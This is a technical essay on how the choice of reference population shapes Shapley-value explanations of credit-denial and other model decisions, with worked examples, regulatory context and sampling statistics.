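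The first applicant had a predicted risk of 29.4%. The age of their credit history accounted for about 60% of the gap, and the number of credit inquiries in the past 12 months for about 31%. The second had a risk of 85.8%. Nair and colleagues grouped correlated features for this applicant, and late payments accounted for 76% of the gap and credit age for 30%, while balances counted slightly in the applicant's favour.

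The first explanation has little to do with the cutoff. In log odds, the reference is at −4.12, the cutoff at −1.10 and the applicant at −0.88. BShap divides up the gap of 3.24 between the applicant and the reference, but only 0.22 of it, or 7%, lies between the applicant and the cutoff. The other 93% lies between the cutoff and a far safer profile. Although the applicant narrowly missed approval, the explanation is mostly about what separates a borderline case from an excellent one. For the second applicant, about half of the gap lies above the cutoff.

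Credit age might still have been the main reason against barely approved applicants, but we can't tell from the example. The reference also isn't a real person, because its values come from ten separate percentiles. Nair and colleagues say that any reference point will work for their method. That is true of the arithmetic, but the reasons in the letter depend on which reference is used.

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, use barely approved applicants instead. They simulated credit records and set the cutoff to decline the riskiest 20%. The CFPB doesn't define "slightly above", so they chose to count applicants as barely approved if their predicted log odds of default were no more than 0.3 below the cutoff. Between 2,199 and 2,564 of the 50,000 applicants fell in this band in each of five runs. In each run, they explained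 400 declined applicants by comparing each with 50 people drawn at random from the band.

The average gap was 1.48. Since no reference is more than 0.3 from the cutoff, the applicants' own distance from the cutoff makes up at least four-fifths of that gap. Late payments were the leading reason for 57% of the declined applicants, and revolving credit, meaning credit cards and similar accounts, for 26%.

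Barely approved applicants can have worse credit records than the average applicant. In this simulation they had an average of 0.62 accounts that had been at least 30 days late, compared with 0.38 for the whole population, because a lender that rejects only a fifth of applicants approves many people with late payments. A rejected applicant's late payments would therefore tend to look worse when compared with the whole population than when compared with barely approved applicants. With a strict lender, such as one that accepts 15% of applications, the barely approved would be much safer than the average applicant.

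The narrow band holds only about 5% of the records, so a small lender may have few people to put in it. It moves whenever the lender moves the cutoff, so an applicant's reasons can change even if their score has not. It also mixes people who reached the same score in very different ways, some with late payments and low balances, others with on-time payments and high balances, and the choice among them matters a lot. When Sudjianto and Burakov used the members of the band most similar to each applicant instead of a random draw, the leading reason changed for 32% of applicants. Replacing the fitted model with the true formula, while keeping the same references, changed it for only about 7%.

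Both papers group related features, which makes the letter harder to write. Sudjianto and Burakov swap a person's credit limit, balance and utilisation together to avoid impossible combinations. This gives one number for revolving credit, which, as they point out, doesn't show whether the problem was high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit. Regulation B requires specific reasons, so the lender still has to choose which of the three to name.

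### Applicants who repaid

The lender could also use people who repaid their loans as the reference. This group differs from approved applicants because the current model approves some people who will later default, and it would turn down some people who repaid loans made under an older policy. Repayers are therefore a poor reference for answering a rejected applicant's question.

References based on repayment are more useful to the lender's own staff, who want to know whether the model separates good customers from bad ones. In the test by Woźnica and colleagues, one customer defaulted after the model rated the risk as ordinary. The customer's use of revolving credit raised the predicted risk relative to all customers and to those who repaid, but lowered it relative to those who defaulted. Someone checking for warning signs would conclude from the first two comparisons that the model had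 detected the heavy borrowing. The third suggests that the model treated the borrowing as fairly mild compared with that of other defaulters, which helps to explain why it underestimated the risk.

Lenders also observe repayment only for people who got a loan. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated an earlier approval policy that accepted 69% of applicants. The default rate was 8.7% among all applicants and 3.3% among those accepted. A reference population of repayers would therefore exclude the 31% who were rejected and include almost everyone who was accepted. If the old policy screened out people with high utilisation, the repayers would have unusually low utilisation, and a new applicant's utilisation would look worse by comparison.

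### Tests of commercial tools

Many lenders buy software to produce their reasons for denying credit. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, and researchers at Stanford tested products from seven companies, along with open-source methods, on credit underwriting models. One test was whether the features that a tool named as reasons for a denial affected the model's prediction. Some tools reliably named features that did, but no tool was best on every test, and different tools could name different reasons for the same applicant.

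The result is more reassuring than the vendors' own papers because outsiders designed the tests, though the companies knew they were taking part and the tools will have changed since 2022. Disagreement between tools doesn't prove that any of them explained the model incorrectly, because they may use different reference populations. A lender comparing vendors first needs to set the same reference population in each product.

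### US rules since 2025

In May 2022, the CFPB (2022) confirmed in Circular 2022-03 that lenders had to give specific reasons for a denial even when they relied on complex algorithms. Circular 2023-03 later covered lenders' use of the CFPB's sample forms. The CFPB said denial notices are meant to prevent discrimination, by making lenders explain themselves, and to help consumers improve their credit or correct mistakes. Preventing discrimination favours using the same reference for every applicant, while helping consumers favours using applicants who were barely approved.

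The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. The withdrawal removed the agency's explanation of how the law applies to complex models but did not change Regulation B or the commentary. Lenders must still give reasons that "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and neither text exempts models that are hard to explain.

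The CFPB (2026) summarised the 2026 amendments to the regulation under three subjects, which were disparate impact, discouraging people from applying, and special programmes for disadvantaged borrowers. Disparate impact means a policy that is neutral on its face but harms a protected group more than others. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page, the agency removed the test for such effects and stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise liability for them. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office. The method for selecting denial reasons was not among the three subjects, and in August 2026 the commentary still contained both methods.

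The amendments matter more to the auditor than to the rejected applicant, because an auditor comparing attributions across all applicants may be looking for the kind of indirect effect that the rule no longer covers. National Law Review's *CFPB Updates ECOA Baseline Review Procedures* (2026) reports that CFPB examiners now use procedures that don't mention disparate impact. That could still change. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr's newsletter, *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026), a lawsuit against the rule was moving forward in late August, and Illinois had enacted its own disparate-impact standard for credit decisions.

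### The EU judgment

The EU approached the question through data protection law. In case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment had rated her credit as too weak. She asked the credit agency how it had reached that result. The EU Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her personal data.

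The Court suggested that an agency might meet the requirement by telling the person to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. An agency that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

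The Court did not prescribe a comparison group, and the kind of explanation it suggested does not rely on group averages. For the applicant in the earlier loan example, such an explanation would be that he would have been approved if his utilisation had been 30% instead of 50%.

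## References matched to the individual

A lender that explains every rejection against one set of approved applicants uses the same references for a 22-year-old with one credit card as for a 60-year-old homeowner. Some researchers instead choose references for each applicant, such as people of the same age or in the same job, or people who resemble the applicant but got a different decision.

### Peer groups

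*Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2022) explains a neural network that predicts whether a person will die within 15 years, trained on the US health survey NHANES I. Given one person who died and one who survived, the network assigns the higher risk to the one who died about 87% of the time.

In their 2021 preprint, *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen and colleagues explained a network's prediction for a 74-year-old man against two reference populations: 1,000 people drawn at random from the training data, and 1,000 men over 60. Against the random sample, age and sex dominated the explanation, because the sample included many women and younger people. Against the older men, sex no longer contributed, age mattered less and physical activity mattered much more. Chen and colleagues suggest that exercise may do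 more for active life expectancy in old age. The network could also simply respond more to activity at that age, or the man's activity could be further from the average for older men than from the average for everyone.

To avoid choosing each peer group by hand, they sorted the survey's participants into eight clusters by age and sex alone. One cluster contained 1,137 men aged 62 to 75. They recommend clustering on meaningful features that people can't change, partly because mixing the features of similar people is less likely to produce an impossible combination.

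Chen and colleagues also tested the peer explanations by replacing the older men's features with the average for older men, starting with the features that had the largest attributions. The predictions moved in the expected direction much faster with attributions based on the peer group than with those based on the general population. Since the test measures movement towards the average older man, it favours explanations that compare people with older men. It shows that the peer explanations answer the question of why a man's prediction differs from those of his peers, which is all that they meant to check, but it can't show that this is the right question.

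When they explained all the men in the cluster against the cluster itself, the attributions for age centred on zero. With an exact calculation, this is true of every feature, whatever the model. A baseline Shapley calculation turns the reference r into the explained person x one feature at a time. Running each order backwards turns x into r, with steps of the same size and the opposite sign, so

φᵢ(x, r) = −φᵢ(r, x)

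If everyone in a group serves as a reference for everyone else, the comparisons cancel in pairs and each feature's attributions average to zero across the group. Peer explanations can therefore show how members of a group differ from one another, but not what they have in common, which is one way matching can hide discrimination.

*A sex-adjusted 7-biomarker clinical aging clock for translational preventative medicine* describes a model that estimates people's age from medical measurements. It compares each patient with healthy people within about two years of the patient's age. Matching on age changes the total of the attributions without removing a feature from the explanation, because age is what the model predicts. Apart from a correction that lines the reference up with the patient's real age, the attributions add up to the gap between the patient's estimated age and the average estimate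 for these healthy people.

The income case that Pliatsika describes uses a peer group defined by work. A logistic regression trained on 2018 census data from California predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, and it is right about 82% of the time. The 28-year-old federal employee wants to know how a higher degree would affect her salary. Schooling became much more important when similar colleagues replaced the whole population as the references. Choosing these colleagues also shifted the averages of features that played no part in the choice, so other attributions could change too.

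The group includes people with higher degrees, which is essential for her question. If Pliatsika had matched her only with colleagues who had the same degree, the group would have looked even more like her peers, but schooling would have had an attribution of zero.

### Why a matched feature gets zero

If every reference has the same value for feature i as the explained person, the feature's attribution is zero for any model. With a single reference r, each difference in the Shapley formula compares the model's outputs on two hybrids that can differ only in feature i. Since xᵢ = rᵢ, the hybrids are the same input and the difference is zero. With many references, the attribution is the average of the single-reference attributions, which are all zero. The result also holds for conditional Shapley values, because keeping only the references that match the person on feature i removes none of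 them.

To guarantee a feature zero attribution, every reference has to match the individual on it. If a tenth of them have a different value, those comparisons can still produce a nonzero attribution. The match doesn't always have to be exact. A model built from decision trees only checks whether a value falls above or below certain thresholds, so it treats the ages 71 and 74 identically if no threshold lies between them.

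Sundararajan and Najmi rely on this rule when they suggest matching the reference to a rejected applicant on features she can't change. Her explanation can then include a missing high school diploma but not her age. Age may still have affected her score, but its attribution is zero because the reference person is the same age.

A lender can match references to an applicant by overwriting the fixed features in each reference with the applicant's values, or by selecting real people who already have those values. In the earlier loan example, the score was 2 × income − 3 × utilisation + 5 × account years, the cutoff was 60, and the applicant had an income of 60, a utilisation of 50 and 6 account years. Suppose the lender compares him with approved applicants and treats account years as fixed. If it overwrites each reference's account years with 6, account years get an attribution of zero and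 the other two attributions stay the same, because the formula is additive. But most references lose points and some fall below the cutoff, so the lender is no longer comparing him only with people it would approve. If it instead selects approved applicants who have 6 account years, all the references are approved, but their other features may differ from those of approved applicants in general, because with fewer account years they needed more points from income and utilisation. If they averaged an income of 80 and a utilisation of 30, his income would get −40 instead of −30.

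Pliatsika suggests keeping features that people can't change out of the calculation, which gives the same attributions as overwriting them. When an applicant asks why the lender rejected him rather than approved him, selecting real people as the reference seems better, as long as there are enough of them.

### Counterfactual SHAP

In explainable AI, a counterfactual explanation describes a change to a person's data that would have led to a different outcome, such as the lower utilisation that would have got the loan applicant approved. Albini, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, combined this idea with Shapley values. All of them worked at J.P. Morgan. For a rejected applicant, their method, Counterfactual SHAP, works like this:

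1. Convert each feature to a percentile, so that an income higher than 70% of those in the training data becomes 0.7.
2. Measure the distance between the applicant and each person in the training data by adding up the differences between their percentiles.
3. Find the 100 nearest people whom the model would approve.
4. Use those 100 people as the reference population for random-baseline Shapley.
5. For each feature, compare their average value with the applicant's. If it is higher, the advice is to increase the feature, and if it is lower, the advice is to decrease it.

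Step 5 is there because an attribution doesn't show whether a person needs to raise or lower a feature. If a model penalises both very low and very high values, two people could have the same attribution for the feature even though one needs to raise it and the other needs to lower it.

The direction rule can give bad advice because it uses the reference people's average feature value, while the attribution uses their average effect on the prediction. Suppose a lender gives points equal to the square of an applicant's years in their current job, and the two nearest approved people have 0 and 10 years. They average 50 points, while an applicant with 6 years gets 36, so job tenure counts against him by 14 points. But the two people average only 5 years, so following the rule would mean shortening his time in the job, which would lower his score.

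The attributions add up to the gap between the applicant's prediction and the neighbours' average, by the sum rule. The closer the neighbours are to the cutoff, the better this total measures how far the applicant is from approval. Albini and colleagues also tried moving each neighbour in a straight line towards the applicant until it reached the cutoff. This brought the neighbours' average prediction very close to the cutoff, and the test results barely changed. It also avoids the problem in Nair and colleagues' credit card example, where most of the gap lay between the cutoff and a much safer profile.

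#### The counterfactual-ability score

Albini and colleagues tested whether an explanation helps people get a different decision by simulating how they would act on it. The simulated applicant changes only the k features that counted most against her, each in the direction the explanation gives. She divides the change among them either in proportion to their attributions or at random, and keeps moving in a straight line until the model approves her. The simulation then adds up the changes in percentiles. If she moves her income from the 40th to the 60th percentile and her utilisation from the 80th to the 70th, the total is 0.3. An explanation's counterfactual-ability is minus this total, so a higher score means she needs a smaller change to be approved.

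They trained models made of many decision trees on three public datasets, which cover home equity credit lines, Lending Club loans and wine quality ratings. They explained up to 4,000 rejected cases from each. The strongest competing method was ordinary SHAP with references drawn from everyone the model decided the other way, which for a lender means approved applicants. The table shows the percentage of cases in which Counterfactual SHAP gave an easier route to acceptance minus the percentage in which it gave a harder one.

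| Features changed | Home equity | Lending Club | Wine quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −7.8 | +7.9 |
| 2 | +3.7 | +1.6 | +15.3 |
| 3 | +6.3 | +5.0 | +15.2 |
| 4 | +5.1 | +9.8 | +12.0 |
| 5 | +6.4 | +17.1 | +9.7 |

Albini and colleagues conclude that their method beats the alternatives on all three datasets. That is a fair summary when people change several features, but on both lending datasets the method did worse at naming the single best feature to change. The largest gains in the first three rows come from the wine dataset, which has no rejected applicants who need an explanation.

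The score also favours the method by construction. Counterfactual SHAP picks the nearest approved people by total percentile difference, and the test then measures cost the same way. The results held up when Albini and colleagues measured cost by straight-line distance instead, but they still calculated that distance between percentiles. The competitors also used worse directions. Counterfactual SHAP used directions calculated for each person, while the others used one set for everybody, based on whether each feature rose or fell with the outcome in the training data. Comparing each person with the average approved applicant would also have given personal directions. Some of the gains may therefore come from the directions rather than the references, and a test that gave every method the same kind of directions would show whether they do.

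The table counts wins but doesn't show how much shorter the winning route was, so a win by one percentile counts as much as a win by 30. The test also treats a one-percentile change as equally hard for every feature. No real applicants took part, and Albini and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to predict what people do with an explanation. Given these advantages, the losses on single features are the most informative results. They suggest that a lender whose letter gives only one main reason would gain nothing from switching.

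### Weighting references by similarity

Neighbourhood SHAP, the method of Ghalebikesabi and colleagues described earlier, weights references by similarity instead of selecting a fixed number of them. If k(x, r) is a weight that shrinks as the reference r gets further from the explained person x, the attribution is a weighted average of one-to-one comparisons:

φᵢ = Σ over r of k(x, r) × φᵢ(x, r) / Σ over r of k(x, r)

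If the weight falls off very slowly, this is ordinary SHAP against the whole population. If it falls off quickly, only people who are nearly identical to x count. If the model has no sudden jumps, its predictions for those people are close to f(x), so by the sum rule the attributions add up to nearly zero.

The method allows references with the same outcome as the individual, unlike Counterfactual SHAP, and the nearest neighbours of a rejected applicant are often rejected themselves. If the neighbours of the applicant in the loan example had weighted averages of 58 for income, 51 for utilisation and 6.2 for account years, his attributions would be +4, +3 and −1, so he would score 6 points more than people like him. This may interest a developer checking the model's behaviour in that region, but the applicant needs 60 more points and learns almost nothing about how to get them.

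*Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (Noorchenarboo and Grolinger, 2025) matches references to events instead of people. Its models detect unusual electricity use, which could be due to a faulty appliance, an open window or theft. When reference samples are drawn at random, an operator can get a different explanation for the same anomaly each time. Noorchenarboo and Grolinger instead select a few similar training samples for each anomaly, giving more weight to the features that matter most to the model overall. Across ten models, five datasets and five explanation methods, this reduced the variability of the explanations by about 38% on average.

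Some of that improvement is expected, because similar references give similar comparisons. More stable explanations would confuse an operator less, but their stability doesn't show that they identify the cause of an anomaly any better. The similarity measure also affects which question the explanation answers. Noorchenarboo and Grolinger use cosine similarity, which compares the proportions between values and ignores their overall size, so a day with exactly half the consumption in every hour would count as a perfect match. That may be useful if the operator wants to know why consumption was so high on a day with an otherwise normal pattern, but not if the pattern itself is the problem.

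### Rational Shapley values

Watson lets the person asking narrow the reference cases, as described earlier. Several sets of references may meet her conditions, so Watson borrows a way to choose among them from decision theory. The person lists the actions she is considering and how much she would value each result. For every candidate set of references, the method calculates Shapley values, uses them to update her beliefs and finds the expected value of her best action. It picks the set with the highest expected value. Watson calls the resulting explanations rational Shapley values and adds this rule to Shapley's original conditions.

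Watson doesn't expect people to have exact figures for their preferences and beliefs, and lets them rank the explanations informally. The tests use real people from the data as references, so the references are always realistic, but there may be few of them where the data are sparse.

#### Three tests

The first test concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that gives US judges a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending. Its training data and code are secret, so Watson trained a model to imitate its scores for violent crime, using records from Broward County, Florida. Of the 264 defendants with the highest predicted scores, 94% were Black, compared with 60% of the whole dataset. Watson chose as references 356 people aged 33 or younger who had at least one prior offence and were in the lower half of predicted risk. Under random-baseline Shapley, the gap between Black and white defendants in the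 attributions for race was significantly larger with these references than with the whole dataset.

This supports the idea that a targeted reference can reveal a pattern that a general one dilutes, although only about 16 of the 264 defendants were not Black. Watson's use of the result is less convincing. In his example, a young Black defendant is deciding whether to sue the makers of COMPAS. Suing is worth 5 to him if the tool is biased and −1 if it isn't, and doing nothing is worth 0. Suing has an expected value of 2 if he thinks there is a 50% chance of bias, and 3.8 if an explanation raises that to 80%. Watson prefers the targeted references because they raise the expected value, even though the defendant would sue either way. But any references that made bias look more likely would also raise it, whether or not the tool was biased.

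The second test uses a model of diabetes progression and two imaginary patients, Bert and Ernie, with identical medical data. Bert would rather eat less fat, and Ernie would rather eat fewer carbohydrates. Watson gives them different references, so the explanations attribute Bert's high risk mainly to body mass index and Ernie's mainly to blood pressure. Either explanation could help a patient choose a diet he will stick to. The model makes the same prediction for both, but Bert's attributions add up to 146 and Ernie's to 129. By the sum rule, the average predicted score of Bert's references was 17 points lower than that of Ernie's.

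The third test uses German credit data. The model approves applicants whose predicted chance of success is at least 0.74, and 189 applicants fall just short, with predictions between 0.70 and 0.74. The average prediction is 0.70, so ordinary SHAP can only explain why they scored slightly above average. One of them, whom Watson calls Ruth, has a prediction of 0.73. Her references are successful applicants with similar demographic characteristics.

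| Feature | Ruth's attribution |
|---|---|
| Gender | 0 |
| Marital status | 0 |
| Age | −0.168 |
| Loan duration | −0.115 |
| Savings | +0.013 |
| Loan amount | +0.061 |
| Job | +0.128 |

Watson concludes that Ruth should consider a shorter loan, since hers was about twice as long as her references' average. That may be good advice, but her age counted against her more than the loan's duration did. Gender and marital status have attributions of zero because the references matched her on both. Age has a nonzero attribution because some references differed from her in age, and it would have been zero too if they had all matched her exactly.

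#### Searching for a convenient answer

People who can choose their own references could keep searching until they find an explanation they like. Watson offers three replies. The search fails if no cases fit the person's conditions. If only a few fit, the attributions will be unstable, and a good statistical test would reveal this. And because people will disagree about the right references, everyone has to state theirs openly.

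The first two replies protect only against very small groups. Someone with a large dataset can try many large groups, each of which will pass a stability test, and report only the most favourable one. Stating the chosen references doesn't reveal how many others the person tried. The problem is worse when the lender chooses the references, since it may prefer explanations that are hard to challenge.

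### What matching costs

Matching on more characteristics quickly reduces the number of similar people available. If a lender has 10,000 approved applicants and matches on five unrelated characteristics with four equally common values each, it will find about ten people per applicant. When Albini and colleagues used a single neighbour instead of 100 on the home equity data, Counterfactual SHAP's lead of 6.4 for five changed features became a deficit of 31.7. Using more neighbours doesn't always help, because the extra ones are less similar. With 1,000 neighbours on the wine data, which has only 3,428 training cases, the lead of 9.7 became a deficit of 37.0. The best number varied between 10 and 100 depending on the dataset.

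The choice of distance measure can determine the main reason in a rejection letter. In the loan example, suppose the lender uses only the nearest approved person as the reference, and two candidates have the same 6 account years as the applicant. Anna has an income of 90 and the same utilisation as him. Boris has the same income as him and a utilisation of 30. Both score 60. If Anna is the reference, the whole 60-point gap is due to income, and if Boris is, it is all due to utilisation.

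If we add up the differences in the example's units, Anna is 30 away from the applicant and Boris is 20 away, so Boris is the reference. In percentiles, Anna could be closer. Her income of 90 might be only 15 percentiles above the applicant's, while Boris's utilisation of 30 might be 25 percentiles below. Neither measure is wrong, but percentile distance counts features the model barely uses as much as those it relies on. Noorchenarboo and Grolinger avoid this by weighting features by importance, but they first have to measure importance by some other method.

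Matched explanations are also hard to compare, even for the same person at two different times. If the applicant's income rises from 60 to 70, he is 30 away from Boris and only 20 away from Anna, so Anna becomes his reference. The attribution of his income changes from 0 to −40, and that of his utilisation from −60 to 0. He earns more and his score has risen from 0 to 20, but the explanation now attributes the rejection entirely to income, which previously had no part in it. This couldn't happen with a fixed reference, because raising a feature that increases the score never lowers its attribution under baseline Shapley.

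An auditor can't simply average matched attributions across thousands of applicants to see which features matter most to the model, because each person's figures start from a different reference prediction. Albini and colleagues point out a similar problem for lenders that combine models. With Counterfactual SHAP, the nearest approved people can differ between two models and their combination, so the attributions for the combination may not equal the sum of the attributions for the two models.

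Matched references may also make an explanation look more like advice than it is. The federal employee wants to know what a higher degree would do for her, but the attribution for schooling measures how her education compares with her colleagues', averaged over many hybrids. Changing only her degree and rerunning the model would answer her question more directly. Even then, the result would apply only to the model's prediction, and her actual salary might not change.

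Counterfactual SHAP shows which features to change and in which direction, but not by how much. Its evaluation finds the amount by changing each simulated applicant's features until the model approves her. Knowing that point would probably be more useful to a real applicant than the attributions, if she can make the changes.

Changing one feature can change others. Watson cites a proof that advice that ignores cause and effect guarantees the desired outcome only if the recommended changes don't affect any other feature. If Ruth shortened her loan, her monthly payments would rise, and if she used her savings to borrow less, she would have less in savings. A lender that gives advice should therefore run the model on the whole application, with every affected feature updated.

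## Sampling the reference group and checking its average

Once a lender has chosen its reference group, comparing an applicant with everyone in it can be slow. With ten features, each comparison can take up to 1,024 predictions, one for every hybrid, so comparing one applicant with 10,000 approved applicants can take about ten million. The lender will usually draw a random sample from the group instead, and the attributions then depend partly on who is in the sample.

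### Putting an interval on an attribution

Merrick and Taly show how to measure this dependence. An RBShap attribution is an average of one-to-one comparisons, so the ordinary statistics of a sample average apply to it:

1. Draw N references at random from the chosen group.
2. Calculate the BShap attributions against each reference separately and keep all N results.
3. For each feature, average the N attributions.
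4. Calculate their standard deviation, s, which measures how much the attribution varies from one reference to another.
5. Report the average with its 95% interval, which is

average ± 1.96 × s / √N

About 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the attribution against the whole group. Halving an interval's width takes four times as many references. Calculating the interval requires no extra predictions, but it does require the separate results from step 2. Software that averages the predictions over all the references before calculating attributions discards those results.

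In the audition example, gender's attribution was −1, −0.5 or 0 in each comparison, with an average of −0.57 and a standard deviation of 0.39. With a sample of 100 references, its average would therefore typically fall between −0.65 and −0.50, and height's between −0.50 and −0.35.

These two intervals don't show whether the sample is large enough to rank gender above height. Both attributions come from the same references and always add up to −1, so a sample that overstates one understates the other. A better check is to calculate the difference between the two attributions for each reference and put an interval on the average difference. The difference averages −0.14 with a standard deviation of 0.77, so with 100 references the interval is −0.14 ± 0.15, which includes zero. About 3% of samples of that size would rank height above gender. With 400 references, the interval shrinks to ±0.08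 and the ranking is fairly reliable. A lender that lists its reasons in order of importance should check the differences this way.

Models with many features add another source of randomness, because twenty features give over a million hybrids per reference and software tries only some of the orders in which features can switch. Merrick and Taly show that the same formula covers both kinds of randomness if the software draws new orders independently for each reference, since the standard deviation then reflects both. The estimate for each reference must also be unbiased, meaning right on average. Randomly drawn orders give unbiased estimates, but KernelSHAP fits a regression to a sample of coalitions. In 2019 Merrick and Taly knew of no proof that this method was unbiased, although their experiments showed no sign of bias.

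The interval isn't available for conditional Shapley values because they are not averages of one-to-one comparisons. The simplest way to check them is to repeat the estimate and see how much it changes.

### Large comparisons that cancel

Merrick and Taly also trained a model on hourly bike rentals from 2011 and explained its prediction of 210 rentals for 9 p.m. on 8 May 2012. The average prediction over the reference hours was 151.

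With 100 references, the attribution for hour of day was about −10, with an interval from −36 to 15. The interval for whether it was a working day ran from −1 to 12, so either feature could have raised or lowered the prediction. With the whole 2012 test set as references, the intervals narrowed to between 0.0 and 5.1 for hour and between 0.6 and 2.0 for working day. The first interval for hour implies a standard deviation of about 130 rentals, so estimating that attribution to within 5 rentals would take about 2,600 references.

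The interval for the full test set applies when those hours are a sample of a larger set, such as all the hours in which the model might be used. Comparing 9 p.m. on 8 May with only the hours in the test set involves no sampling error. Similarly, a lender that compares an applicant with everyone it approved last year gets an exact comparison with that group, but only an estimate of how the applicant compares with the kind of people it approves in general.

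Hour had the largest attribution of any feature, ignoring the sign, in over 60% of the one-to-one comparisons. But its average attribution settled at about 3 rentals, compared with 47 for temperature, which makes hour look unimportant.

To find out what was cancelling, Merrick and Taly used k-means, a standard clustering method, to sort the reference hours into five groups with similar attributions, as they did for the Lending Club borrower.

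| Share of reference hours | Average prediction | Hour | Temperature | Working day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27.6% | 28 | +140 | +32 | 0 |
| 32.5% | 131 | +31 | +38 | +3 |
| 16.5% | 128 | −57 | +107 | +13 |
| 12.9% | 309 | −86 | +14 | −28 |
| 10.5% | 375 | −247 | +58 | +16 |
| All | 151 | +3 | +47 | +1 |

Multiplying each group's attribution for hour by its share gives +49 from the first two groups and −46 from the other three, which add up to roughly the +3 in the bottom row. If we ignore the signs, hour moved the prediction by at least 95 rentals on average.

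The average is still correct. An evening hour is probably much busier than the middle of the night and much quieter than rush hour, so the time of day does little to explain why this hour differs from an average one. This does not mean that the model's predictions depend little on the time of day.

A narrow interval doesn't rule this out. As the sample grows, the interval for hour shrinks, but the standard deviation stays at about 130. Merrick and Taly recommend checking a plot of the individual attributions and measures of their spread before relying on the mean. A simpler figure for an applicant might be the share of references against which a feature counted in their favour.

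### Sorting references by the reasons they give

Merrick and Taly applied the same clustering to the income prediction from their test of uniform sampling. That prediction was for a highly educated person, but the predicted probability of earning more than $50,000 was only about 0.06.

| Share of references | Average prediction | Relationship | Capital gains | Education | Marital status | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
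| 55.3% | 0.04 | +0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| 28.0% | 0.31 | −0.09 | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.21 | −0.03 |
| 10.2% | 0.67 | −0.15 | −0.01 | −0.15 | −0.28 | −0.02 |
| 4.4% | 0.99 | −0.04 | −0.70 | −0.06 | −0.12 | −0.01 |
| 2.1% | 0.67 | −0.04 | +0.01 | −0.47 | −0.14 | +0.03 |
| All | 0.24 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.10 | 0.00 |

More than half of the references have predictions about as low as this person's. Comparing the person with them explains almost nothing, but including them pulls every average towards zero. Education gets −0.01 overall because it counts in the person's favour in comparisons with 28% of the references, but against the person in comparisons with three smaller groups. Almost all of the −0.03 for capital gains comes from the 4.4% of references with an average prediction of 0.99.

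The 10.2% group and the 2.1% group have the same average prediction, 0.67, so by the sum rule this person's attributions add up to the same total against either group. Marital status is the main reason for the lower score against the larger group, and education against the smaller one. Averaging over both groups would mix two different answers to why this person scored lower than people with a prediction of about 0.67.

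Clustering has limits. Merrick and Taly chose five groups arbitrarily, after finding that more groups make the summaries more precise but less concise. Clustering also doesn't describe the people in each group, so somebody has to look at them before telling an applicant "compared with people like this". Small groups also need large samples. A random sample of 100 references would contain about two people from the smallest group above, and 12% of such samples would contain none.

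Rare references can also make the interval misleading. A sample of 100 could easily include two or eight people from the 4.4% group, which would put the attribution for capital gains at about −0.01 or −0.06. If only 1% of references produce a large attribution, 37% of samples of 100 will include none of them. In those samples, the standard deviation will be too small, so the interval will be too narrow and centered on the wrong value.

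### What 100 references leave to chance

Samples of 100 references are common. In 2019, Merrick and Taly noted that the official implementation of KernelSHAP gave a warning when a user supplied more than 100 references. According to *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, SHAP's official tutorials and documentation widely use samples of this size.

The same 2026 study tested how much explanations change when only the reference sample changes. The researchers trained five kinds of model on four datasets and explained each test case five times, drawing a new sample of 100 references each time. In their main example, a neural network gave a loan applicant from the German credit data a 94% probability of being a bad risk. The top three features were credit amount, existing credits and loan duration in one run, and savings, checking account and credit history in another.

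| Feature | Median attribution over five runs | Range | Runs in which it was in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 3 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 3 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 3 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 1 |

This applicant is an extreme case. For the median applicant in that dataset, three features were in the top three in at least four of the five runs. But with the same kind of network, the set of the top four features still differed in about 36% of the pairs of runs, averaged over four ways of choosing the references. In each of those pairs, a US lender that listed the top four as its reasons would have sent a different set depending on which run it used.

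The results were worst on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers with ten features. Two runs disagreed about the most important feature 43% of the time, compared with 4% for the German credit data and 6% for a small diabetes dataset. The attributions themselves changed very little, but several were small and similar in size, which probably explains why minor changes reordered the features. For several models on this dataset, explanations of confident predictions varied at least as much as those of borderline ones.

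Increasing the sample from 100 to 1,600 references reduced the share of pairs with different sets of top three features from 49% to 19% for Give Me Some Credit.

The researchers warn that their tests don't fully separate the effect of drawing references from the effect of sampling coalitions, but comparing the three datasets suggests how to distinguish them. Give Me Some Credit has only ten features, so the software could evaluate every coalition, which means the disagreement must come almost entirely from the references. The diabetes data has eight features, and the disagreement fell to about zero when the researchers used all 313 training cases as references. The German credit data has 16 features, and the software evaluated only 1,024 of the 65,536 coalitions. Even with every training case as a reference, the top three still differed in about 9% to 13% of pairs for the neural networks,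 so a larger reference sample can't remove all the disagreement there.

The researchers call the results of different runs "internally valid" explanations and recommend reporting how they vary. Repeated runs help an auditor find unstable explanations. For an applicant, though, the different results are better understood as estimates of one number, because each feature has exactly one RBShap attribution once the lender has fixed the model, the group and the payoff rule. Five runs with 100 references each take as much computation as one run with 500, and if the software evaluates every coalition, the average of the five runs equals the result of the larger one. A lender that can repeat the calculation should therefore pool the runs and report the average with its interval.

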